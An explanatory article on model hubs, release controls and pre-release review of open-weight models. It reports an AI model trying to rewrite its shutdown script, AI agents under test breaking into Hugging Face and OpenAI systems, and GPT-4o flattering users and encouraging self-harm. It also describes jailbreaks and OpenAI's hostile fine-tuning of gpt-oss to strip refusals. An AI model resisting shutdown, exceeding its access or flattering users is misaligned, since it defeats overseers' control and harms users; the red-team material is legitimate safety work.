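# Public model hubs and the review of AI models and datasets before release

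## What counts as releasing a model or dataset, and what is a model hub?

A model hub is a website that stores AI models, datasets and demos in versioned repositories and lets other people find and download them. The largest is Hugging Face, with more than 3 million public models. Companies, universities and individuals build models in private or semi-private environments, and a hub is one of the places where they publish them. Before publishing, an organisation may carry out a release review, which is a set of checks followed by sign-off from someone with the authority to refuse. This review is not technically enforced, and anyone with an account can make a model public with an upload command.

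An artifact is anything a project could publish: the model itself, a dataset, code, a demo, or the accompanying documents. A release happens when people outside the organisation can obtain or use an artifact, and the place where they do so is a release surface. People say a company has "released a model" both when it puts a chatbot on its website, which lets the public use the model without obtaining a copy, and when it uploads the model's files to a hub, which lets people download the model itself.

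### One small model, file by file

SmolLM2-135M is a language model small enough to run on a phone, trained and published by Hugging Face's own researchers. The number in its name refers to its parameters, or weights, of which it has about 135 million. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output, according to the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report on the public availability of weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. At two bytes per number, the weights of SmolLM2-135M fill a file of roughly 270 megabytes. Anyone with that file and a little standard software can run the model and alter it.

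Training starts from more or less random numbers and adjusts them over many steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Hugging Face's team trained SmolLM2 on 2 trillion tokens, according to the model's documentation. The text came from FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational value), DCLM (another filtered web collection), The Stack (source code), and new datasets that the team filtered itself.

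A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M Intermediate Checkpoints* provides a series of them for researchers who study how a model changes as it learns. There is one for every 240,000 steps, or about 250 billion tokens, which makes about eight over the whole run. Each is a complete model that anyone can load and run, though the earlier ones are less well trained. The finished model is also a checkpoint, the one its developers decided to stop at or build on. So a file that a developer regards as a by-product of training may be a usable model to an outsider who obtains it.

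The files are stored in a repository, a folder that keeps a record of every change. The repository for Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M* contains the weights in a format called safetensors, a 704-byte configuration file that software uses to assemble the model, the files used to cut text into tokens, and a README of about 6 kilobytes. The README is the model card, which describes the model's uses, training, test results and limits. Datasets have a similar document called a dataset card.

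Each saved change to the repository creates a new revision, identified by a hash, a short code computed from the repository's content and history. At one point, the record for SmolLM2-135M listed ten changes. The latest, with a hash beginning 93efa2f, had the note "Update README.md", which describes an edit to the documentation and doesn't mention the weights. A publisher can also replace the weights without changing the model's name or card. A reviewer who wants to approve one fixed set of files therefore has to approve a particular hash, because the name "SmolLM2-135M" covers whatever the repository contains at the time. The software that loads a model normally fetches the current version, but it also accepts a hash or a label, such as "step-240000" for the first of the intermediate checkpoints. Only a hash ensures that users get the same files each time, because a publisher can later point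 a label at different ones.

The example also shows that the parts of one project can be released at different times. When the team published the weights, it promised in the card to release its newly filtered datasets "soon", so for a time anyone could download the model but not everything used to make it. Such a model is usually called open-weight, which means only that anyone can download the weights, whatever the licence says and whether or not the data and code are available. The team also trained the model further on example conversations and tasks to make a second version that follows instructions. This second version is a derivative model. Outsiders with the weights can make their own derivatives by further training, by compression, or by merging several models into one. NTIA observes that this usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch.

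### What a hub provides

Hugging Face builds its hub on Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for code. Models and datasets have their own repositories. A third kind of repository, called a Space, holds a demo, which is a web app that lets visitors try a model in the browser while it runs on someone else's computers. Visitors can also test many models through a box on the model's page, and developers can call them from their own software through companies that run the models for a fee. Companies, universities and non-profits can open organisation accounts, which gather their members' work on one page and let administrators decide who may change what.

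Not everything stored on the hub is public. Hugging Face also markets it as a workplace for private teams, and mentions licensing and privacy as reasons to keep a dataset private. It has added a type of storage called buckets for training checkpoints, logs and other intermediate files. Buckets don't keep earlier versions of overwritten files, which is convenient during training but makes them a poor place to approve files from. An organisation can therefore keep unfinished work and finished releases under the same name on the same website, separated by an access setting.

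Other sites offer similar services. ModelScope, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched in 2022, is the main Chinese hub and also combines models, datasets and demos. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary best known for data-science competitions, hosts datasets and models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest host for source code. It was not designed for weights, and its limit of 100 megabytes on ordinary files is too small even for SmolLM2-135M unless the developer uses a separate large-file service. Many projects therefore keep their code on GitHub and their weights on a hub. One release may consist of several repositories on two or more sites, and each repository has its own settings to configure correctly.

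A developer can also release a model without a hub. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI published the weights of its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution. A hub mainly makes files easier to find. GitHub told NTIA that the default state of anything posted online is "obscurity" and that wide availability depends on platforms and on sharing. Posting a file publicly does not immediately put it in everyone's hands, but obscurity may not protect a publisher who has made a mistake, because a single stranger who downloads the file can pass it on.

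### Release surfaces, and which of them can be closed again

Most releases go through one of five channels: a public repository, a hosted demo, an API, a gated repository or a preview under a code name. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back. Users of a gated repository must identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download. In a preview under a code name, a developer lets the public try a model before announcing it, often on a website that compares models, and hides its real name or maker.

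| Release surface | What the user receives | Can the publisher watch use? | Can the publisher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | The files: weights, data, code, documents | No. The publisher sees download counts at most | It can take down the page, but not the copies people have made |
| Gated repository | The same files, after the gate | No, though it has a record of who obtained access | It can refuse new downloads, but not recall earlier ones |
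| Hosted demo | The model's answers, on a web page | Yes, if whoever runs the demo keeps records | Yes |
| API | The model's answers, sent to the user's own software | Yes | Yes, for everyone or for one customer |
| Preview under a code name | Answers from a model with a hidden identity | Yes, though the website that hosts the preview may hold the records | Yes |

The last column divides the table in two. With a demo, an API or a preview, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partner controls, and switching off those computers ends access. With either kind of repository, users get their own copies of the files. NTIA concludes that developers who publish weights cannot later withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. Hugging Face can delete a repository, but people who already have the weights can still share them by other means.

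A developer that revokes access to a model cannot take back the answers users have collected, and users can even train other models on those answers. Keeping control of the weights also doesn't guarantee control of the model's behaviour. NTIA notes that people get round the safeguards of closed models with carefully worded prompts, and sometimes through further training that the developer itself sells through its API. Some influence over a model can remain even after its weights are released, because a very large or heavily used model tends to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand to take it down. A model the size of SmolLM2 runs on a laptop, without any such operator. Licences can forbid certain uses of downloaded weights, but they are hard to enforce against users nobody can see.

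A large part of the appeal of downloadable weights is that the developer cannot see how they are used. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' or customers' records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer learns nothing about misuse. It also cannot rely on the safeguards it built in, because a user with the weights can remove those safeguards through further training and then distribute the altered model.

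As with weights, deleting a dataset's repository does not delete the copies other people have made, or any models they have trained on the data. If the files contained someone's medical history, publishing a corrected version does not undo the disclosure.

A company that finds a fault in a model behind an API can repair or withdraw it the same day, so some of its checking can happen after launch. A company that publishes weights cannot recall them, so it has to finish checking before release, when it knows least about the model. NTIA points out that most research on what these models can do examines models that are already public, so evidence of a serious risk might appear only after release. A developer can reduce this problem somewhat by giving the weights to a few vetted researchers first, or by publishing a basic model and keeping the version it has adapted for customers behind an API.

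### Who runs the main hub

Hugging Face is still an independent company, led by its co-founder and chief executive, Clément Delangue. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the price as just over $12.93 billion in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The sale has not closed. As of 4 December, the companies were still aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme.

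A hub's owner decides who may publish there, what the site scans for and what it removes, so promises about openness matter to every other publisher. Huang wrote that the hub would keep supporting open models "from every model builder", as well as competing clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on it or deploy through it. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a small website that tracks corporate promises, Nvidia made three commitments in a filing with the US securities regulator: the platform stays open, model makers and users can keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and other chipmakers' products stay supported. Huang made the fourth promise, that Nvidia hardware will not be compulsory, on his personal social media account, which the site cites, and also on Nvidia's corporate blog, which makes it a company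 statement, though a less formal one than a securities filing. The difference between a personal promise and a company one briefly looked important in November, when Huang left Nvidia. He was back in his post by 1 December, and Delangue said the upheaval had not derailed the sale.

Huang's post sets no time limit on the promises and names nobody who could enforce them. By Huang's account, Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, so the sale would give one of the hub's biggest publishers ownership of the platform that the others use. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that US Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to hurt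 its rivals. The department declined to comment.

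## How do organisations keep development work apart from what they publish?

Because a single upload command is enough to publish a model, an organisation that wants to review every release has to arrange its storage and accounts so that most developers can't run that command on the public copy. It typically keeps unfinished and finished work in separate places, gives different people permission to change each, and moves an artifact to the finished area only after it passes set checks, a step engineers call promotion.

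### Staging, production and the model registry

The practice comes from software engineering. Programmers who run a website normally try out a change in a development environment, then install it in staging, a close copy of the live site hidden from customers, and finally in production, the live site itself. Fewer people have access at each step. According to *Model Registry Workflows*, part of the manual for MLflow, a widely used open-source program that tracks machine-learning work, this separation lets teams develop quickly without making production unstable.

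For models, the usual tool is a registry, an internal catalogue that lists each model by name, with numbered versions and a record of the training run that produced each one. Developers can attach tags to a version. MLflow's *Model Registry* suggests "validation_status: pending" for versions still under test and "validation_status: approved" for those cleared for deployment. Developers can also give a version an alias, such as "candidate", and later move it to another version. In one of MLflow's examples, a command copies the version with that alias from a model called "regression-model-staging" to another called "regression-model-production".

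An "approved" label in a registry can be added or removed with one line of code, so it is reliable only if the organisation limits who can edit it. Some registries build in more of the approval procedure. Older versions of MLflow had fixed stages for each model version to move through, and Databricks, which sells a hosted version of MLflow, offers a record of who requested, approved or rejected each move. A newer approach gives each environment its own models and permissions. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of letting data scientists read production models but not change them.

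For mature systems, MLflow's developers recommend promoting the code and training the model again in each environment. That suits a sales forecast that a company retrains every night, but not a large language model, which costs too much to train twice and would end up with different weights from the ones the reviewers tested. Publishers of weights therefore have to promote the trained files and make sure that nobody changes them on the way.

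### Where the unfinished work is kept

Training produces many more files than anyone will publish, and on Hugging Face most of them belong in storage buckets. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* warns that deleting a file from a bucket removes it immediately and permanently. Buckets can be public or private, and in the example commands the developer has to add "--private" to get a private one.

When Hugging Face (2026) launched buckets in March, it described a "working layer" and a "publishing layer" that stay separate, and promised a way to promote final weights directly from the first to the second. In July, this feature was still planned. Until it exists, developers have to download the files from the bucket and upload them to a repository, which is slow but hard to do by accident.

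A private repository keeps its history but hides it from outsiders. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, other users can't find it in search results or copy it, and if they visit its address, they get an error message as if it didn't exist. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* recommends using branches, which are parallel lines of work inside one repository, to separate "work in progress" from "production-ready" code. Branches stop the two from getting mixed up, but the privacy setting covers the whole repository, so a draft on a side branch of a public repository is also public.

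Private space also costs more. Hugging Face gives a free account 100 gigabytes of private storage, but up to about 5 terabytes of public storage for work it considers useful to others, according to its *Storage limits*. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it doesn't fit in the free private allowance. Paying customers get at least a terabyte and can buy more at $25 per terabyte per month. That price is low for a company, but it gives a student or volunteer group a financial reason to do unfinished work in public.

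### Who can write, and who can publish

By default, much of an organisation's private work may be open to all its members. Resource groups divide it up. In Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, each repository belongs to at most one group, and only members of that group can see its private repositories. Members have one of four roles:

- "Read" lets them look at and download the group's repositories.
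- "Contributor" also lets them create repositories and change those, but not anyone else's.
- "Write" lets them change, rename or delete any repository in the group.
- "Admin" also lets them decide who belongs to the group.

Administrators can also invite outsiders, such as external testers. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, they can now do this from a private repository's settings page, and the guest gets access only to that repository's group.

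A separate setting controls who can make repositories public. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a "Private only" option, under which every new repository starts private and only the organisation's administrators can change its visibility. GitHub's *Restricting repository visibility changes in your organization* recommends a similar restriction to avoid exposing sensitive information.

These settings control when a repository becomes public, but they do not restrict uploads to one that is already public. Each new upload there is public immediately, so anyone with write access can publish, whatever the visibility settings are. An organisation may therefore keep two accounts on the hub. Its developers work in a test organisation set to "Private only" and have no write access to the publicly known release organisation. Resource groups can provide much the same separation within one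 account and are easier to run, but the same administrators then control both development and release.

A person or program still has to upload the files to the release organisation. Programs prove their identity to the hub with a token, which works like a long password. If a company's publishing program uses an employee's token, the program may have all of that employee's rights, and it can stop working when the employee leaves. In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced service accounts, which belong to the organisation rather than to a person. Administrators can limit these accounts' tokens to what one task needs. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) also announced a way to publish from an automated pipeline on GitHub or GitLab without storing a token that could leak, because the hub checks the identity of the pipeline itself. However, anyone who can edit the pipeline's instructions may be able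 to publish through it, so the organisation has to protect those instructions as well.

Developers' own access tokens need limits too. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes a policy that requires an administrator to approve each token before it works on the organisation's files. An administrator can also block a leaked token from those files, but it keeps working on its owner's other projects until someone cancels it entirely. These limits are becoming more important as developers give their tokens to AI agents, which can then do whatever the tokens allow. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, for example, Hugging Face offers a tool that lets a coding agent upload a model and write its card.

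The audit log records who did what, when and from roughly where, including changes to a repository's visibility. But the events listed in Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* don't include downloads. If somebody makes a private repository public by mistake, an administrator can find out who did it and how long it was public, but not who downloaded it.

Most of these controls require a paid plan. Resource groups, "Private only", token approval and audit logs come with the Team and Enterprise plans, while service accounts come only with Enterprise. A small group on a free account can choose between public and private but has few other controls, so it has to rely on its members' habits.

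### One checkpoint from the training cluster to the public page

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 14 gigabytes. The laboratory has an internal registry and two organisation accounts on Hugging Face, one for tests and one for releases.

The training cluster saves a checkpoint to a private bucket every few hours. At step 90,000 the developers decide the model is good enough. They download that checkpoint, since a later job could overwrite it, and compute a SHA-256 hash of each file, a 64-character code that depends only on the file's contents. Changing a single weight would change the code. They enter the model in the registry as version 12, with the file hashes, the training run it came from and the status "pending".

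The developers then upload the files to a private repository in the test organisation, which creates a revision with its own hash, such as 4c1e9ab. An administrator freezes this candidate by moving the repository into a resource group where the developers can read it but not change it, though they can continue training elsewhere. If the reviewers find a fault, the developers have to submit a new version with new hashes.

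The reviewers load the model by the hash 4c1e9ab, not by its name, and carry out whatever checks the laboratory requires. Someone outside the development team then changes the status in the registry to "approved" and records the hashes next to the decision. The approval covers only those files. If a developer makes a compressed version for laptops the next day, it has different weights and hashes, and nobody has reviewed it, even if everyone in the laboratory considers it the same model.

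An automated job now copies the approved files using two service accounts, one that can only read the candidate and another that can only write to a new, empty, private repository in the release organisation. The job downloads the files on the approved list at revision 4c1e9ab and uploads them to the new repository. It does not copy earlier versions, training logs or abandoned scripts. The new repository gets a different revision hash because the hash depends on the repository's history as well as its files. To check that the files have not changed, the job compares their SHA-256 hashes with those in the registry. Hugging Face also uses SHA-256 to identify large files, so outsiders can make the same comparison if the laboratory publishes its list of hashes.

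Finally, an administrator of the release organisation, who isn't one of the developers, checks that the model loads from its new page and makes it public. The audit log records who did this and when. The developers still have no write access, so any later correction to the weights has to go through the same process.

A laboratory with a single organisation account can copy files from one repository to another without downloading them. Hugging Face's *Upload files to the Hub* describes an operation that does this for chosen files from a named revision. The "Duplicate" button is quicker still, and it reduces the history of a model or dataset to a single entry. But a duplicated Space, which hosts a demo, keeps its full history, so a laboratory that wants a demo without that history has to upload the files again.

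The procedure takes extra time and storage, and it prevents outsiders from seeing how the model was developed. The laboratory itself depends on its registry to trace the public files back to a training run. If the registry entry is missing or wrong, nobody may be able to say later which data went into the model.

### What becomes visible when a private repository turns public

Hugging Face recommends a shorter route in its release checklist. The publisher checks that the documentation and code examples are accurate and complete, then switches the repository to public in its settings. The checklist also advises publishers to document known limitations and biases, and to consider gated access for models that people could misuse, but it doesn't include approval by anyone else. The public repository has the same weights as a clean copy would, but it also contains everything else the team left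 there while it was private.

GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that when a repository becomes public, everyone can see its code, as well as the history and logs of its automated jobs, which may include the names of other internal repositories. GitHub also switches off any rules the team has set about what people can upload. The owner has to confirm the change by typing the repository's name and clicking a button. Making the repository private again doesn't undo the release, because copies that other users have made on GitHub in the meantime stay public.

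In March 2025, Hugging Face's description of switching a repository from private to public explained what a private repository hides, but not what happens to its old contents when it becomes public. Most of the answer follows from how the hub stores files. Git keeps every past version of a file, even after someone deletes it, and Hugging Face points this out when explaining why deleting old backups doesn't free any space. So if a developer deletes a file of customer emails from a private repository on Monday and makes the repository public on Tuesday, anyone can open an earlier revision and read the emails.

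For large files such as weights, the repository contains only a pointer, a short text that identifies the real file, which the hub stores elsewhere. Hugging Face warns people trying to free up space that deleting the pointer leaves the real file in storage. A team can delete the real file through the repository's settings, or squash the history, which replaces all earlier revisions with a single new one. Neither step can be undone, and squashing also destroys the record of how the project developed. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, says that squashing was meant for reducing the number of saved changes, not for deleting data. The reply suggests keeping checkpoints in a temporary repository and deleting the whole repository once the final ones are ready.

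Discussions are part of the repository too. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that the hub stores proposed changes inside the repository they concern, where people can still fetch them on request. After someone edits a comment, readers can still see its earlier versions through a link above it. Hiding a comment permanently removes it from everyone's view. The team can also turn off discussions for the whole repository, but this hides them only until somebody turns the feature on again. The public may therefore still be able to find a reviewer's old remark that the training data contained a client's contracts.

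A careful team can clean up a repository before opening it, but it has to find everything that shouldn't be there, and it may publish a secret if it misses something. The team can instead make a clean copy containing only the files it has listed for release. If it forgets to list a file, somebody can add it the next day, so I expect this kind of mistake to do much less harm in almost every case.

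The advantage of simply switching a private repository to public is that users get the exact revision the reviewers approved, under the same hash. This works well for a repository that the team created for the release and never used for anything else, but it causes problems when people have worked in the repository for months.

### Candidates on the hub or in-house

Marking files "private" on a shared hub hides them from other users, but not from the company that runs the hub. Hugging Face's privacy policy lets it look at private content for security or legal reasons, with or without the owner's consent, according to *Company Access to Private Content*, a page on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, a competing laboratory that keeps its release candidates there would be storing them with a company that publishes hundreds of its own models.

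Someone who breaks into the hub may also reach private files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI reported in August that they had also downloaded four private code repositories.

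An organisation can instead keep candidate models and datasets on its own systems until someone approves them. Its developers needn't change tools to do this. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes how a company can run a private registry that works with Hugging Face's own upload and download software. To publish the files, someone then has to send them to another company's website, so nobody can publish them just by choosing the wrong setting.

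In-house storage has its own weaknesses. In JFrog's registry, a second upload under the same version number permanently replaces the first if the user has permission to overwrite, so the administrator has to withhold that permission from anyone who could alter a candidate. The organisation also becomes responsible for its own security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. A university group with one part-time administrator is unlikely to protect its servers better than Hugging Face does.

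The choice depends mostly on how much harm an early leak would do. If a model might fail its review because it is dangerous or its training data contains confidential material, the organisation has a strong reason to keep it off the hub until the review is over. For a small group with an ordinary model, a private repository is probably safer than a shared folder and makes it easy to invite outside testers.

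An organisation can also review the model in-house, then copy only the approved files to a private repository on the hub. It spends a day checking that the page, the model card and the download all work before making the repository public. A leak during that day would expose only a model that the organisation had already decided to release.

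## What is checked before a model's weights are published, and who decides?

The laboratory in the last example changed its model's status from "pending" to "approved" once the reviewers had finished. Hugging Face doesn't specify what reviewers must check, so each publisher writes its own list. A thorough list starts with questions that can settle the matter with little work, then moves to tests of what the model can do, and ends with sign-off.

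### The checks in order

A medium-sized laboratory might divide the work like this:

| Check | What the reviewers examine | What should stop the release | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Licences of the base model and training data, contracts with suppliers | A term that forbids publication, or a source nobody can trace | A lawyer |
| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | A score at or above a threshold set beforehand | The safety team |
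| Behaviour | Answers to harmful requests and to attempts at manipulation | Serious failures that users couldn't guard against themselves | The safety team |
| Hostile further training | Dangerous skills after the testers have removed the safeguards | The altered model reaches the threshold | The safety team, with outside advice |
| Files | Format, malware, stray passwords, hashes | Unexplained code, a secret, or a file that differs from the tested one | A security engineer |
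| Documents | Model card, licence text, code examples | A false claim or an undisclosed known danger | The release manager |
| Sign-off | The record of all the other checks | A failed or missing check | A manager outside the development team |

Rights come first because mistakes there are so hard to repair. If the developers started from another company's model, under a licence that allows research but not redistribution, they would have to begin again from a different base. If they trained on a dataset they had no right to use, its influence is spread through all the weights, and the reliable way to remove it is to train again without that dataset. The licence on the finished model matters too, because a publisher can only grant rights that it holds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two open-weight models released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets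 recipients alter, share and sell them.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it complies with a request, while behaviour tests measure whether it complies with harmful ones. A poor behaviour score doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI found its gpt-oss models about as resistant as its hosted model o4-mini to known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini when a user tried to override the instructions of the operator (whoever was running the service). In one such test, the larger model kept to the operator's instructions 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI published these scores and released the models anyway, noting that developers could train them further to resist such attacks.

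The file check covers format because older models often come as "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs when someone loads them. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them, and Hugging Face recommends converting to it. Some repositories also include scripts that the loading software runs, and a reviewer has to read those. A malware scanner can't find harmful behaviour trained into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that this danger grows when many people have altered a model, as is often the case with derivative models, because any of them could have added a hidden trigger.

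The documents published with a model need more than proofreading, because developers will build products on it without being able to ask its makers about it. The gpt-oss models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions without removing them. The reasoning may therefore contain false or offensive text, and the model card tells developers not to show it to users unfiltered. A developer who missed that warning could easily put the raw text on a public website.

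The person who signs off on the release doesn't repeat the tests but must confirm that each one was done. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 before anyone had run the required toxicity test.

### Why weights need a stricter test than an API

A company that offers a model through an API tests a whole system, which can include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring for customers who keep making such requests. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. A publisher can supply filters with it, but as Casper and colleagues point out, users can trivially switch them off.

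A provider's filters can make a large difference to how a model behaves. The safety organisation Concordia AI reported a test of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, about a week before DeepSeek published a new safety policy in December 2026. In 12% of trials with the provider's filters on, and 40% with them off, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A reviewer could reasonably use the 12% figure when deciding about an API, but the 40% figure is the relevant one for a download, and it applies only if nobody alters the weights.

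Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have trained specifically to disable safeguards. They write that this works on any model with enough effort, so protective techniques can only make it harder. Ordinary further training can also weaken safeguards, even without bad intent.

Problems found after release are harder to fix when a model's weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists monitoring after release as one of the sources for the company's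 risk assessments, but a publisher of weights has to do without most of that monitoring.

How often a model refuses unsafe requests is a poor measure of the harm it could do once its weights are public, because the tests cover the model as released and a determined attacker would use a modified one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open-weight releases for relying on this measure, citing the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore tried to build a harmful modified version of gpt-oss themselves before the company published it.

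### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI had to assume that many people could run them.

OpenAI measured its gpt-oss models against its own rules for severe risks, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The unaltered gpt-oss-120b fell below the threshold in all three areas. OpenAI then examined whether an attacker could raise the model's capabilities to that level in biology or cybersecurity. The team left out self-improvement because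 the model was so far below the threshold that it was unlikely to reach it with further training.

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In the first stage, it rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

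For biology, the team next trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it worked, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biological risk tests. The team also trained it on public and in-house biology questions, and on finding mistakes that another model, o3, had inserted into laboratory procedures. Finding mistakes in procedures was the skill in which gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts.

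The results varied a good deal between tests:

- On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The hostile version scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%.
- On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, it scored one point above o3.
- On 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, each with an error to diagnose, it scored below o3. No model reached 36.4%, the mark that separated the top fifth of the 12 experts who took the test.

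The zero in the first test shows that a refusal score reveals little about weights that anyone can retrain. Overall, the hostile version ranked below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. This comparison measured ability but not how easily an attacker could get hold of each model, and o3 was available only through OpenAI's own services.

The extra training did little to improve the hostile model's cybersecurity skills. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set at professional level, the model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. It also could not break into any of five simulated computer networks unaided. Most failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools badly or abandoned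 promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

That explanation makes the cyber result less reassuring over time. The weights of gpt-oss don't change, but people can run them inside better software that keeps track of the task and divides it among several copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and that other researchers had already done better with more elaborate ones. They also estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, though on a live system the attempts would attract attention.

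OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering its training text and roughly halving some biology data. It found no substantial difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose biology data it had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering did remove such knowledge, and suspect that the results depend heavily on how developers filter. Until that is clearer, a publisher can't count filtering as a safeguard without testing the finished model.

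The evidence about the published files is also partly indirect. Wallace and colleagues ran their experiments on a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in ability to the release, and they did the hostile training only on the larger model. Both choices are defensible, because the checkpoint was close to the release and a smaller model is usually less capable.

### What the outside reviewers could change

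OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method of hostile training. METR tests advanced AI models, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and tests, and a one-hour session with the team.

They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. The company added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and built a new test from material that wasn't online, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers. At least two of these improvements could have produced a worse result for OpenAI.

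The company also explained in the model card why it had turned down the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model generate several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- They wanted to drop one laboratory test from the risk threshold because it covered real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a signal no other test provided.
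- They proposed measuring how far an open model could help an attacker with the steps that a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last reply is the least convincing. An attacker would ask about real weapons, and closed models do refuse those questions. The proposal was aimed at that situation. OpenAI's answer shows that its test questions couldn't measure the problem, but not that the problem is small.

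SecureBio also ran its own tests. On average, the model with hostile training performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the best open-weight model available for comparison. Outside reviewers could influence the method and supply evidence, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made the decision. It concluded that even after hostile training, the model had not reached the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity.

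### Who signs at the large developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied to gpt-oss. Under its rules, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but cannot prevent one, because the company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI has been rebuilding these rules since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August the company described its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September it proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it aspires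 to turn such documents into safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation regulators expect, but doubts that AI can yet match aviation's rigour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail what this involves in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

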